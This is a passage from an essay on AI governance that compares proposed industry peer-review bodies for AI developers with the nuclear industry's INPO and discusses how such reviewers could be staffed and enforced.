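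Manheim still thinks the attempt is worthwhile. He recommends that developers identify and address risks, use red teams (people who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses) and put safety ahead of profit. An executive can order the first two immediately. The third is leadership commitment itself, and recommending it does not show how executives will come to have it when a rival is about to release a better model.

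Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue for industry bodies, which could supply some of that missing pressure. Nuclear power offers a precedent, since INPO's peer reviewers report problems to chief executives whether or not the executives are worried. Like nuclear operators, AI companies have a reason to care about one another's mistakes, because a disaster at one would probably lead governments to restrict them all. If every developer had to pass the same review, a cautious executive would also lose less to competitors by delaying a release.

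INPO would be hard to copy in AI because it borrows many of its reviewers from other utilities, which seldom lose customers by showing each other how they run a reactor. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted METR's evidence because it could help other developers. A body for AI would therefore need its own experts and would have to pay them enough to keep them from joining the companies they review.

A reviewer would also need a way to deal with a company that ignores it. INPO can bypass a chief executive and appeal to the board. A reviewer at Anthropic could appeal to a board whose majority the trust elects, but the founders would still control most other votes. INPO also had more than persuasion behind it at Peach Bottom, because the NRC had already shut down the plant when INPO called for a change of culture there.
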